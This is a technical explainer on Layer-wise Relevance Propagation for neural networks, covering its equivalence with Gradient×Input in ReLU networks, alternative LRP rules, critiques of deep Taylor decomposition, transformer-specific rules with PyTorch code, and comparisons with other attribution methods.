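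The proof depends on the fact that a ReLU's output equals its pre-activation times its derivative. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) uses the same property to prove that, in a ReLU network without biases, multiplying each weight by the output's derivative with respect to that weight and summing over the whole network gives the output times the number of weight layers. This can also be seen from LRP-0. Each message is a_i w_ji · ∂y/∂z_j, which equals the weight w_ji times the output's derivative with respect to w_ji. Without biases, the messages that cross any one layer of weights sum to the output, so each layer contributes the output once to the total.

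### Zero denominators

Because LRP-0 divides by z_j, Bach and colleagues warn that messages can become arbitrarily large when z_j is small. They propose adding a small constant ε to the magnitude of the denominator. In a ReLU network that uses LRP-0 throughout, the division cancels out of the message, because a unit's relevance shrinks along with its pre-activation z_j. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore recommend Gradient×Input as a way to get LRP's result without its numerical instability.

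The formula is well defined for a ReLU with a negative pre-activation, because the relevance is zero and the denominator is nonzero. If the pre-activation is exactly zero, the formula gives 0/0. Setting the messages to zero then matches the usual convention that the ReLU's derivative at zero is 0.

Scores on the two sides of such a point can differ widely. At (3, 3) in the example network, the pre-activation of h₃ is zero. Just below the line x₂ = x₁, the input scores are close to 6 and −12, and just above it they are close to 0 and −6, while the output stays near −3. Gibaru and Nyiri prove that LRP-0 scores jump in this way at a ReLU's kink. On the image classifier VGG-16, they found that a perturbation with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁵ changed the LRP-0 map by 1.5%, while the maps from the other rules they tested changed by 0.06 to 0.11%.

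A unit without a ReLU, such as the output, can have a zero denominator even when its inputs make nonzero contributions. At (1, 1.5), the three hidden units contribute 1.5, −2.5 and 1 to the output y, so y is 0. For the first hidden unit, LRP-0 would have to compute 1.5/0 times a relevance of 0. Cancelling y algebraically before substituting numbers gives the hidden units 1.5, −2.5 and 1, the same as their Gradient×Activation scores. A program that instead adds ε to the denominator returns zero for every unit, however small ε is, because the output's relevance is 0.

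### Pooling and convolution

Max-pooling has no weights for dividing up the relevance, so it requires a separate argument. LRP sends all the relevance of a pooling unit to the input with the largest value. The gradient also passes only to that input, whose activation equals the pooling unit's, so the two methods agree across the pooling step.

Bach and colleagues justify the winner-takes-all rule as the limit of a family of averages. When the inputs are non-negative, each receives a share of the relevance proportional to its p-th power. With inputs of 4 and 3, the larger gets 57% at p = 1 and 95% at p = 10, and its share approaches 100% as p grows. If two inputs tie for the maximum, this limit gives half to each, whereas a gradient program may give everything to one of them. The two methods are then equal only if they break ties in the same way. Gibaru and Nyiri point out that the scores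 can also jump when a different input becomes the largest, and that this affects every LRP rule they study.

Average pooling is a weighted sum with equal weights, so the proof already covers it. If four activations of 2, 0, 6 and 0 go into a pooling unit, it outputs their average, 2. If the unit's relevance is 10, LRP-0 assigns the activations 2.5, 0, 7.5 and 0. For Gradient×Activation, the network output's derivative with respect to the pooling unit must be 5, since 2 × 5 = 10. The derivative with respect to each of the four activations is a quarter of that, 1.25, and multiplying it by the activations also gives 2.5, 0, 7.5 and 0.

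The proof also covers convolutions, which compute a weighted sum at each position of the image. They reuse the same weights at every position, but the proof doesn't require the weights to differ. The same reasoning applies to skip connections, which add an earlier layer's activations to a later layer's. If a unit feeds into several layers, its relevance is the sum of the messages from all of them, just as its derivative is the sum of a term from each.

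### Leaving out the bias

Some versions of the rule divide by the sum of the weighted inputs without the bias. In the example network, this changes only the messages from h₁, the one unit with a bias. Its denominator falls from 3 to 2, so x₁ receives (3/2) × 9 = 13.5 and x₂ receives (−1/2) × 9 = −4.5. Adding the unchanged messages from h₂, −3 and −1, gives 10.5 for x₁ and −5.5 for x₂. These scores sum to the full output of 5, but they no longer equal Gradient×Input.

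Bach and colleagues also mention the option of keeping the bias in the denominator and then distributing its relevance over the inputs. Splitting the bias's relevance of 3 equally between x₁ and x₂ gives them total relevances of 7.5 and −2.5.

| Treatment of the bias | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Sum of input scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the denominator | 6 | −4 | 3 | 2 |
| Left out of the denominator | 10.5 | −5.5 | none | 5 |
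| In the denominator, then shared equally | 7.5 | −2.5 | none | 5 |

Leaving the bias out of the denominator makes the input scores sum to the output, but it brings back the problem of small denominators. At (1.1, 1), the weighted inputs of h₁ sum to 0.1, while its bias raises its activation to 1.1. The inputs then get scores of 35.2 and −34, although the output is 1.2. With the bias included, the inputs get 2.2 and −4, and the bias gets 3.

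Leaving out the bias also makes the scores depend on where in the network a constant is added. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(x₁ + 1) + ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂ + 1) are the same function, x₁ + x₂ + 1. At (1, 1), leaving out the bias gives scores of 2 and 1 for the first network and 1 and 2 for the second. Including it gives 1 and 1 for both, with the remaining 1 assigned to the bias. These scores agree because they equal input times gradient, and the gradient depends only on the function.

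### Why papers disagree about the equivalence

Bach and colleagues use both denominators. They introduce their rule using a small network with no biases, where they divide by the weighted inputs alone. Their later formula for general multilayer networks includes the bias in the denominator. In a network with biases, only the second formula is equivalent to Gradient×Input.

Shrikumar and colleagues state that their proof needs the bias in the denominator, but they are wrong to add that conservation needs it too. When the denominator contains only the weighted inputs, their shares sum to 1 and conservation holds. Including the bias makes the sum of the input scores fall short of, or exceed, the output.

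Papers also describe that total differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* defines conservation as an axiom that the input relevances sum to the output, with no allowance for biases. By that definition, LRP-0 with the bias in the denominator is not conservative, since its input scores in the example sum to 2 rather than 5. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) write that the relevances of a text's tokens sum to the logit, but explain in a footnote that this is strictly true only if all biases are zero. They suggest setting the biases to zero to test whether an LRP program works correctly.

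In a network without biases, the two denominators are equal, so the two descriptions agree. The input scores sum to the output under both.

### The conditions for exact equality

LRP and Gradient×Activation give identical scores under these conditions:

- Between the scored units and the chosen logit, the network contains only affine layers, ReLUs and max-pooling. Convolution, average pooling and skip connections count as affine. So does batch normalisation with stored averages, provided that its constants count as biases.
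- LRP follows the basic rule in every layer.
- Every denominator includes the bias.
- No denominator includes a stabilizer such as ε.
- Relevance starts at the value of the chosen logit, with zero for all other logits.
- Both methods treat ties and zero pre-activations in the same way.

The network condition excludes many current architectures. For example, Gibaru and Nyiri report that LRP-0 does not equal Gradient×Input on the image classifier ConvNeXt-Tiny. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) shows that the rule with the stabilizer ε differs from ordinary backpropagation only in the factor it applies at each ReLU, and that this difference disappears at ε = 0.

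LRP-0 scores are proportional to the starting value. Starting from 1 instead of 5 in the example would divide every score by 5 and leave the ranking unchanged. Starting from a probability causes a less obvious mismatch with Gradient×Input. If the example network ends in a sigmoid, LRP passes the probability of 0.993 back to the logit unchanged, regardless of the sigmoid's shape. The inputs then get about 1.19 and −0.79, compared with 0.040 and −0.027 under Gradient×Input. Shrikumar and colleagues avoid the mismatch by explaining the value before the final nonlinearity.

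A tutorial from TU Berlin, where several of LRP's inventors worked, includes code for the standard set-up, which sets the top layer's relevance to that layer's activations and keeps only the entry for the correct class. The sum in the denominator of the tutorial's propagation rule includes the bias, as index 0.

To explain the difference between two logits, LRP-0 can start with the first logit's value at its unit and the negative of the second logit's value at its unit. Each step of the rule is linear in the relevance it passes on, so the result is the first logit's scores minus the second's, as with Gradient×Activation.

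### Three published proofs

Shrikumar and colleagues gave the first proof in 2016. They take the layer types one at a time and then follow relevance through two successive weighted sums. The middle unit's activation appears in one numerator and one denominator, so it cancels and leaves the product of the two weights. Setting the initial relevance equal to the output cancels the last denominator. They extend this brief argument to deeper networks by repetition, without a formal induction. They also treat the denominator as equal to the unit's activation, which is true only for active units, and cover inactive ReLUs separately in words.

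Kindermans and colleagues published a proof by induction in an appendix later that year. It covers ReLUs and max-pooling together by summing only over active units and the paths that pooling leaves open. Treating biases as constant inputs makes the denominator the full pre-activation. They do not consider a stabilizer.

Ancona and colleagues, who credit both earlier proofs, split the argument in two. In Proposition 1, they show that for any activation function f, LRP equals the input times a modified gradient, in which backpropagation multiplies by f(z)/z at each nonlinearity instead of by the derivative f′(z). The induction is the one given above without the final cancellation, so the ratio a_j/z_j stays in the formula. In Proposition 3, they add that for a ReLU this ratio is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative, the same as the derivative.

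This version is the most informative of the three because it shows which single step depends on the ReLU, but it needs a few qualifications. Ancona and colleagues call the method ε-LRP but assume that ε is small enough to ignore, so their proof applies to LRP-0. Their main text puts the bias inside the sum in the denominator, which would count it once for every input, but the proof correctly puts it outside. They also argue that f(z)/z approaches f′(0) as z approaches zero, which cannot hold for a ReLU because the ratio is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. The ratio does stay bounded, which is what they need to rule out exploding scores.

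### What follows from the equality

Kindermans and colleagues conclude that LRP-0 is a valid decomposition of the function the network computes at the given input. In the example, this is the affine function 2x₁ − 4x₂ + 3, and LRP-0 returns the values of its three terms at (3, 1). *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) arranges such terms for a classifier in a matrix, with a row for each class, a column for each input and a final column for the biases. Each row sums to the class's logit, and a numerical check found only a rounding error of about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the sums.

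Because of this equality, LRP-0 needs no special code for each type of layer. One ordinary backward pass and a multiplication give all the scores. The documentation of LXT, a software library for applying LRP to transformers, explains the connection in *How does the Input\*Gradient Framework work?*. The first step of LRP divides the starting relevance by the output, and if the two are equal, the result is 1, the value from which backpropagation starts.

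Bach and colleagues presented LRP as an alternative to derivatives. They wrote that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its derivative there. This is true of functions in general, but the output of a ReLU network equals the sum of its inputs and biases, each multiplied by the output's derivative with respect to it. They also wrote that LRP differs from partial derivatives. This is true of LRP as a family of rules, but on a ReLU network LRP-0 differs only in multiplying the derivative by the input.

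These properties do not make the scores a good explanation. Kindermans and colleagues caution that the decomposition assumes data free of noise and distracting patterns. Although LRP-0 conserves relevance at every step, it can miss an input's influence, just as the gradient can. At (1, 1.2) in the example, x₁ receives messages of 3, −1 and −2, which sum to zero, yet setting x₁ to zero would double the output.

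If a researcher computes LRP-0 and Gradient×Input for the same ReLU network and the heatmaps match, this confirms that the software works, but the second heatmap adds no evidence about what the network relies on.

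## LRP rules and network layers for which the equality fails

LRP-0 and Gradient×Activation give equal scores on a ReLU network because an active unit's activation equals its pre-activation, so the two cancel. The cancellation fails for most other activation functions and for LRP rules that divide relevance differently. Layers that rescale activations or multiply them together also break the equality, and transformers contain many such layers.

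### Activation functions other than ReLU

Ancona and colleagues showed that LRP-0 multiplies by f(z)/z wherever backpropagation multiplies by the derivative f′(z) of an activation function f. The ratio appears because LRP passes a unit's relevance unchanged from its activation f(z) to its pre-activation z. If that relevance is m times f(z), it is also m · f(z)/z times z, so the factor changes from m to m · f(z)/z.

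On a graph of f, the ratio is the slope of the straight line from the origin to the point (z, f(z)), and the derivative is the slope of the curve at that point:

| Function | z | f(z)/z | f′(z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 2 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 50.25 | 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | −0.01 | −49.75 | 0.25 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 69.8 | 0.50 |

Because tanh(0) = 0, the ratio tanh(z)/z is the average slope of tanh between 0 and z. At z = 2, this average is about 0.48, while the derivative is about 0.07. LRP-0 therefore gives the inputs of a saturated tanh unit scores of larger magnitude than Gradient×Input does.

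The sigmoid and softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU, output 0.5 and about 0.69 at z = 0, so the ratio of output to z grows without limit in magnitude as z approaches zero, and it changes sign there. Suppose two inputs contribute 5 and −4.99 to a sigmoid unit whose output we want to explain. The pre-activation is 0.01 and the output is 0.5025, which LRP-0 divides into about 251 and −251. Gradient×Input gives about 1.25 and −1.25. If the second contribution changes to −5.01, the output hardly changes, but both LRP-0 scores reverse their signs.

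Ancona and colleagues compared four convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits, each with a different activation function. With sigmoid or softplus units, LRP concentrated its scores on a few pixels and gave no meaningful explanation. They only speculate that the large ratios are the cause, but the arithmetic supports this explanation, since a few pre-activations near zero are enough to produce such scores.

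The modified gradient also makes LRP simple to implement in a few lines. Ancona and colleagues register f(z)/(z + ε) as the "derivative" of each nonlinearity in TensorFlow, where ε is a small constant meant to prevent division by zero. TensorFlow's ordinary gradient function then returns the LRP factors. However, their code adds ε without giving it the sign of z, so a tanh unit with a pre-activation of exactly −ε still causes a division by zero.

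### The ε, γ and αβ rules

Even in a ReLU network, most LRP users don't apply LRP-0 in every layer. The common alternatives change how a unit j divides its relevance. Write c_i = a_i w_ji for the contribution of unit i to the pre-activation z_j, and count the bias as one more contribution. Let c_i⁺ be c_i if it is positive and zero otherwise, and c_i⁻ be c_i if it is negative and zero otherwise. The shares are then:

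| Rule | Share of unit i | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | c_i / z_j | Divide in proportion to contributions |
| LRP-ε | c_i / (z_j + ε · sign(z_j)) | Avoid very small denominators |
| LRP-γ | (c_i + γc_i⁺) / Σ_k (c_k + γc_k⁺) | Favour positive contributions |
| LRP-αβ | α · c_i⁺/Σ_k c_k⁺ − β · c_i⁻/Σ_k c_k⁻, with α − β = 1 | Weight positive and negative contributions separately |

The rules differ most when contributions nearly cancel. If a unit receives contributions of 5 and −4.9, LRP-0 assigns the two inputs 50 and −49 times the unit's relevance. These factors are about 4.5 and −4.5 under LRP-ε with ε = 1, and about 1.96 and −0.96 under LRP-γ with γ = 1. LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 assigns all the relevance to the first input. LRP-γ is the same as LRP-0 at γ = 0. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, note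 that it approaches LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 as γ grows.

In the example network at (3, 1), the contributions to the output are 9, −4 and 0. With ε = 1 the denominator there rises from 5 to 6, so h₁ receives (9/6) × 5 = 7.5 and h₂ receives −3.33. In the layer below, the denominators rise from 3 to 4 for h₁ and from 4 to 5 for h₂. The input x₁ then gets (3/4) × 7.5 from h₁ and (3/5) × (−3.33) from h₂, which add up to 3.63. The value ε = 1 is large for such a small network and serves only to make the effect visible. Repeating the calculation for the other rules gives:

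| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Bias of h₁ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 6 | −4 | 3 | 5 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 3.63 | −2.54 | 1.88 | 2.96 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 4.44 | −1.28 | 1.84 | 5 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 3.75 | 0 | 1.25 | 5 |

The ε rule loses about 2 of the 5 units of relevance, because adding ε to the denominators makes the shares sum to less than 1. In a ReLU network, it multiplies the backward signal at each active unit by z/(z + ε), where z is the unit's pre-activation. Strongly active units pass on nearly all their relevance, but a unit with a pre-activation of 0.1 would pass on only 9% at ε = 1.

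With α = 1 and β = 0, x₂ scores zero although raising it lowers the output, because the rule drops negative contributions. h₂ gets no relevance from the output because it lowers y, and x₂ gets none from h₁ because it lowers h₁. A larger β restores negative scores but also enlarges them. With α = 2 and β = 1, h₁ receives 10 and h₂ receives −5. Both inputs raise h₂, so there is no negative contribution for β to weight, and the formula distributes a total of −10 instead of −5. If a program corrects this by dividing only the −5 between the inputs, they end up with 11.25 and −11.25, and the bias with 5.

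LRP-γ can fail when a unit's pre-activation is negative, as a logit's can be. At (3, 3), h₁ and h₂ contribute 3 and −6 to the output. Setting γ = 1 doubles the positive contribution, so the denominator is 6 − 6 = 0 and the scores are undefined. At γ = 0.9 and γ = 1.1, the denominators are −0.3 and 0.3, so the scores are very large and each changes sign between the two settings.

The scores from these rules also depend on how a network computes its function. At (1, 1), the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 gives each input of y = x₁ + x₂ a score of 1. For positive inputs, a network with three hidden ReLUs can compute the same function using y = 3ReLU(x₁) − 2ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂). For this network, the rule gives x₁ a score of 1.5 and x₂ a score of 0.5 at the same point. Gradient×Input gives each input a score of 1 in both networks.

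### Deep Taylor decomposition

If the rules disagree, we need a reason to prefer one of them. LRP's proponents have most often cited the theory of deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues first posted in 2015. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) reconstruct the theory in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* and argue that it can't provide such a reason.

In a first-order Taylor expansion around a root, a reference point where the function is zero, the products of derivative and distance account for the function's whole value. Deep Taylor decomposition expands the relevance of each unit separately, as a function of the layer below. Montavon and colleagues gave several reasons for not expanding the whole network at once: a root may be hard to find, it may differ from the input only by a tiny adversarial change, and the gradient of a deep network is noisy.

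Take h₁ = x₁ − x₂ + 1 in the example, whose value at (3, 1) is 3. Many points make it zero, and each gives a different division of the 3:

| Choice of root | Root | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce only inputs with positive weights (z⁺ rule) | (0, 1) | 3 | 0 |
| Take the nearest root (w² rule) | (1.5, 2.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Scale both inputs by the same factor | (−1.5, −0.5) | 4.5 | −1.5 |

The z⁺ rule is LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0, here without the bias in the shares. The last row is LRP-0 without the bias in the denominator. Under the w² rule, x₂ gets a positive score because its value of 1 is below its value of 2.5 at the root, and lowering x₂ raises h₁.

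Any division of the 3 into s and 3 − s corresponds to the root (3 − s, 4 − s). The explanation depends on which root is chosen, and Sixt and Landgraf find no principled way to choose one. Montavon and colleagues originally chose rules by the range of a layer's inputs, using the z⁺ rule for non-negative inputs, for example. A later overview of LRP recommended mixing LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ and asking users which explanations they understand best.

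Sixt and Landgraf prove two results about the full recursive procedure. If the roots stay the same for all inputs near x, the scores take the form

gradient × (input − root)

plus a term for the relevance at the root. If the root is zero and has no relevance, this is Gradient×Input, which deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on. In the example, a fixed root at (2, 1) gives scores of 2 and 0, which account for the rise in y from 3 at the root to 5.

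If the roots vary with the input, the relevance passed to the next layer also depends on how quickly they vary. The theory doesn't restrict this rate, so a suitable choice of roots can produce any explanation. A smooth activation function such as softplus would avoid the borders between linear regions, but Sixt and Landgraf show that each additional layer then requires a derivative one order higher.

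In practice, LRP software approximates each unit's relevance as its activation times a positive constant, instead of searching for roots. For Gradient×Activation, that factor is the derivative of the output, which need not be positive. In the example, it is 3, −1 and 2 for the hidden units. The approximation also requires every root to lie in the same linear region as the input, because the gradient may be quite different in other regions. Sixt and Landgraf tested this on 1,000 random inputs to a small network with random weights. For each of the four rules they tried, some roots had a different gradient from the input and so lay in another region. Some roots had the same network output as the input, so the distance from the root could not explain the output.

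The network was untrained, which is enough for a counterexample but doesn't show how often roots leave the region in trained networks. The proofs show that deep Taylor decomposition gives no reason to trust LRP-γ or the z⁺ rule over LRP-0. These rules may still give good explanations, but the case for them has to rest on experiments.

### Rules that ignore later layers

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, starting from the last layer. The last layer determines the predicted class, so an explanation of the prediction should change when its weights do. For many methods, including several LRP rules such as the z⁺ rule, the heatmap stayed almost the same.

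The z⁺ rule multiplies relevance by a matrix of non-negative shares at each layer, which makes the result depend less on where the relevance started. Suppose every layer has two units, and each passes 75% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 25% to the other. After five layers, relevance that started entirely at the first unit is split 0.516 to 0.484, and relevance that started entirely at the second is split 0.484 to 0.516. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. These multiples differ only in size, and heatmap software usually removes that difference by rescaling the scores.

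Negative shares can keep the explanations from becoming alike. If the shares in the same small network are 150% and −50%, relevance that starts at the first unit becomes 16.5 and −15.5 after five layers, and relevance that starts at the second becomes −15.5 and 16.5. The two explanations are clearly different, but their large opposing scores also show how noise can grow.

Sixt and colleagues measured the effect on 200 ImageNet photographs with the classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. They propagated pairs of random relevance vectors and compared their directions in lower layers, where a cosine similarity of 1 means the same direction. Nearly all the methods reached at least 0.99, but LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, a related method that compares activations with those at a baseline, did not. LRP-αβ converged at the common setting α = 2 and β = 1. It converged less strongly on VGG-16 at α = 5 and β = 4,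 but such high settings make the heatmaps noisy.

For one photograph, the researchers computed heatmaps for both "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" with α = 1 and β = 0. After both maps were rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, the total absolute difference between them was only 0.000371. The researchers suggest that others had overlooked the problem because pictures in standard datasets usually show one object. A heatmap that outlines the object looks right whichever class it is supposed to explain.

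A common remedy is to use LRP-0 in the final fully connected layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this makes the maps differ between classes, but the relevance from the final layers only rescales coarse areas of the image, and the fine detail within each area stays the same. The remedy does not solve the problem on ResNet-50, because the network averages each feature map before its last layer and the relevance starts out evenly spread.

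In 2022, Arras, Osman and Samek reported results that seemed to contradict this. They tested LRP on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects, and found that the z⁺ rule highlighted the objects each question was about. Sixt and Landgraf trained a similar network, with an accuracy of 93.47%, and compared 1,000 heatmaps. The heatmaps changed with the question but looked the same for a wrong answer as for the right one. This type of network combines the question with the image features before the final layers, so a heatmap can depend on the question without reflecting how the network selected its answer.

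### Bounds on the size of LRP scores

Binder and colleagues read the same insensitivity as a strength. They write LRP as a product of share matrices, as Sixt and colleagues do, and ask how large the scores can become. If the total relevance at the output is 1, the positive scores t layers further down sum to at most

2ᵗ⁻¹(1 + β)ᵗ

under LRP-αβ with α = 1 + β. For β = 0, all scores lie between 0 and 1. No weights appear in these bounds, whereas the corresponding bound for the gradient contains the product of the sizes of all the weight matrices. For LRP-γ, they prove a bound only if γ is large enough for the positive contributions to outweigh the negative ones, so the weights still matter indirectly.

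The bounds are intended for averaging heatmaps over copies of an image with added noise or altered colours, as researchers often do. A smaller range of possible scores means that fewer copies are needed. If scores lie between 0 and 1, about 185 copies guarantee with 95% probability that the average for a given pixel value is within 0.1 of its expected value. This guarantee is weak because a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and the average score across them is far below 0.1. For β > 0, the bound also grows quickly with depth, and the range reaches about 3.2 billion in a 16-layer network with β = 1.

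The experiments are more informative than the bounds. For each of 1,000 ImageNet images, Binder and colleagues averaged heatmaps over two separate sets of altered copies and measured the distance between the two averages. The median distance was between 337 and about 38,000 times as large with Gradient×Input as with LRP at β = 0, depending on the network and the type of alteration. Most of this is a difference in scale. On EfficientNet-V2-S with 25 noisy copies, rescaling each averaged map to the same length reduced the ratio from 1,478.5 to 6.5. LRP at β = 0 still gave steadier heatmaps after rescaling, but by a much smaller factor.

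Binder and colleagues argue that the independence from weight sizes explains why LRP maps change little when the last layers receive random weights. Sixt and colleagues take this lack of change as evidence that the maps don't explain the decision. The bounds can't settle the disagreement, because a heatmap that ignored the last layers would also be bounded and change little. Settling it requires a test of whether the scores track what the network uses.

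The supplement to *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (CVPR 2026) includes a test of this kind, which perturbs the highest-scoring regions first and measures how fast the output falls. Results on 1,000 ImageNet images got worse when β was too high or γ too low. For the vision transformer SwinV2-Tiny, the supplement shows that γ = 10 is too low and γ = 1,000 is suitable. At γ = 1,000 the γ rule is close to the z⁺ rule, so the objection from Sixt and colleagues applies most strongly to the settings that do well in this test.

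A newer attempt at a common theory, *A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework* (Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues, 2026), describes backward attribution as a game between two players who move through the network. Gradients and all versions of LRP-αβ correspond to different equilibria of this game. This makes the rules easier to compare, but it is not enough on its own to choose between them.

### Why transformers break the equality

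A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector and updates these vectors in a series of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and a small feed-forward network (MLP). Normalization layers keep the vectors at a similar scale. Gradient×Activation can still be computed everywhere, but its scores no longer add up to the output, even if the network has no biases.

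The simplest normalization layer, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the square root of the average of its squared entries. For the vector (3, 4), this divisor is √12.5 ≈ 3.54, so the first output is 3/3.54 ≈ 0.85. Increasing the first entry raises this output directly but also raises the divisor. The output's derivative with respect to the first entry is about 0.18, so that entry's score is 3 × 0.18 = 0.54. The second entry affects the first output only through the divisor, which gives a derivative of about −0.14 and a score of about −0.54.

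The scores sum to zero although the output is 0.85. This always happens with RMSNorm, because multiplying the input vector by any positive number leaves the output unchanged, and by Euler's theorem the scores for such a function sum to zero. In practice the sum differs very slightly from zero because software adds a tiny constant to the divisor. The same is true of LayerNorm, which first subtracts the average of the entries. Language models usually normalize the final vector before computing the logits, so the Gradient×Activation scores of the unnormalized vector sum to zero for every logit.

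Products have the opposite effect, since the scores of two multiplied activations sum to twice their product. Attention multiplies activations in two places. It computes a token's new vector as a weighted sum of value vectors, where both the weights and the value vectors depend on the tokens. It computes the weights by applying a softmax to products of query and key vectors.

Many MLPs also multiply two sets of activations entry by entry, so that one gates the other. A typical gated unit computes SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) is g times the sigmoid of g. At g = 1 and u = 2, the output is 1.46. Gradient×Activation gives 1.86 to g and 1.46 to u, a total of 3.32.

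### Replacement rules for transformers

To restore conservation, LRP for transformers treats some quantities as constants in the backward pass. In 2022 Ali, Schnake and colleagues proposed doing this with the divisor of a normalization layer and with the attention weights. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, instead lets relevance pass through the attention weights. The main replacements are:

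| Operation | Replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm, LayerNorm | Constant divisor | Each entry keeps its own relevance |
| Attention | Constant attention weights | All relevance goes to the value vectors |
| GELU, SiLU | Identity rule | Relevance passes through unchanged |
| Product of two activations | Half rule | Each factor receives half |

Treating the divisor as constant in the RMSNorm example gives the first entry a score of 0.85 and the second a score of 0. The scores now sum to the output, but they omit the second entry's effect on the divisor. Setting that entry to zero would shrink the divisor and raise the first output from 0.85 to 1.41.

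The identity rule again uses the ratio f(z)/z in place of the derivative. For GELU and SiLU, smooth relatives of the ReLU that pass through the origin, this ratio stays between 0 and 1. The derivative can even have the opposite sign. For GELU at z = −1, the ratio is 0.16 and the derivative is −0.08. Binder and colleagues report that the rule works in practice for GELU. Arras and colleagues point out that early implementations of Ali and colleagues' method applied LRP rules only inside the attention layers and did not redistribute relevance through the MLPs.

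For the gated unit, the half rule assigns 0.73 to u and 0.73 to SiLU(g). The identity rule then passes the 0.73 from SiLU(g) to g, so the relevances of u and g sum to 1.46, the unit's output.

All these rules fit into an ordinary backward pass. In PyTorch, detach() keeps a value in the forward pass but makes backpropagation treat it as a constant:

```python
import torch

def rms_norm(x):              # constant divisor
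    r = x.pow(2).mean(-1, keepdim=True).sqrt()
    return x / r.detach()

def attend(weights, values):  # constant attention weights
    return weights.detach() @ values

def silu(z):                  # identity rule
    return z * torch.sigmoid(z).detach()

def product(a, b):            # half rule
    p = a * b
    return 0.5 * p + 0.5 * p.detach()
```

The network's outputs stay the same, but Gradient×Input now returns LRP scores. In a sense, this restores the equality, but for a different function: a network whose divisors, attention weights and sigmoid gates are frozen at their values for the current input. Ancona and colleagues had excluded products from their formulation and expected rules for products to need special code. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the newer approach to obtain relevance scores from a trained forecasting model in one backward pass, and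 RelP applies it to hidden units in language models.

Researchers still disagree about how to handle attention. If the attention weights are treated as constants, the scores show which value vectors supplied the output but not why the network attended to them. Suppose a question mark makes the model attend to a name earlier in the text. The name's value vector receives the relevance, and the question mark receives none for directing attention there. Achtibat and colleagues criticised the constant-weight rule for this omission, and their method, AttnLRP, did better in tests that insert or delete inputs in order of their scores.

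The half rule's scores also depend on the order of multiplication, even when the function is the same. If a network computes (a × b) × c, the rule gives half the relevance to c and a quarter each to a and b. If it computes a × (b × c), the rule gives half to a and a quarter each to b and c. In *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), You, Zeng and colleagues prove that AttnLRP's rules for products can assign different scores to networks that compute the same function, and confirm it in experiments with linear attention, a variant of attention without the softmax. They also suspect that passing relevance through the softmax makes the scores a poorer estimate of the effect of removing a token. If so, the constant-weight rule may estimate this effect better, even though it omits that step.

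Even rules that conserve relevance inside every block can lose some at the input. Transformers encode word order separately from the words. According to *Revisiting LRP*, earlier versions of LRP for transformers ignored this positional information and therefore violated conservation. The paper instead treats each input as a pair of a token and a position, with rules that assign relevance to both.

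## Comparison with Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley values

Gradient×Input estimates how much the output changes when a feature moves from zero to its present value, assuming the slope at the present value stays constant over that range. Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion and Shapley values estimate the same kind of change without that assumption, starting from a baseline that the user chooses. The methods agree on linear models if they share a baseline, but in a ReLU network the scores depend on where a method measures the slope. LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input on these networks, so the comparisons also apply to LRP-0.

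### How each method measures the change

Write f for the network's function, x for the input, x′ for the baseline and n for the number of features.

| Method | Score of feature i | Passes through the network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ at x | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · average of ∂f/∂xᵢ on the straight line from x′ to x | Usually 20 to 300 forward and backward |
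| DeepLIFT (Rescale rule) | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · modified gradient | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Occlusion | f(x) − f(x with feature i at x′ᵢ) | n + 1 forward |
| Shapley values | Average change in f when feature i moves from x′ᵢ to xᵢ, over all orders of moving the features | Up to 2ⁿ forward |

Written as an integral, the Integrated Gradients score is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

These scores always satisfy completeness. By the chain rule, the output changes along the line at the rate Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ, and integrating this rate from α = 0 to α = 1 gives f(x) − f(x′). Software approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. With a single point at x and a zero baseline, the result is Gradient×Input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, which introduced the method, recommends checking that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′) and using more points if they don't.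 A translation model needed 100 to 1,000 points.

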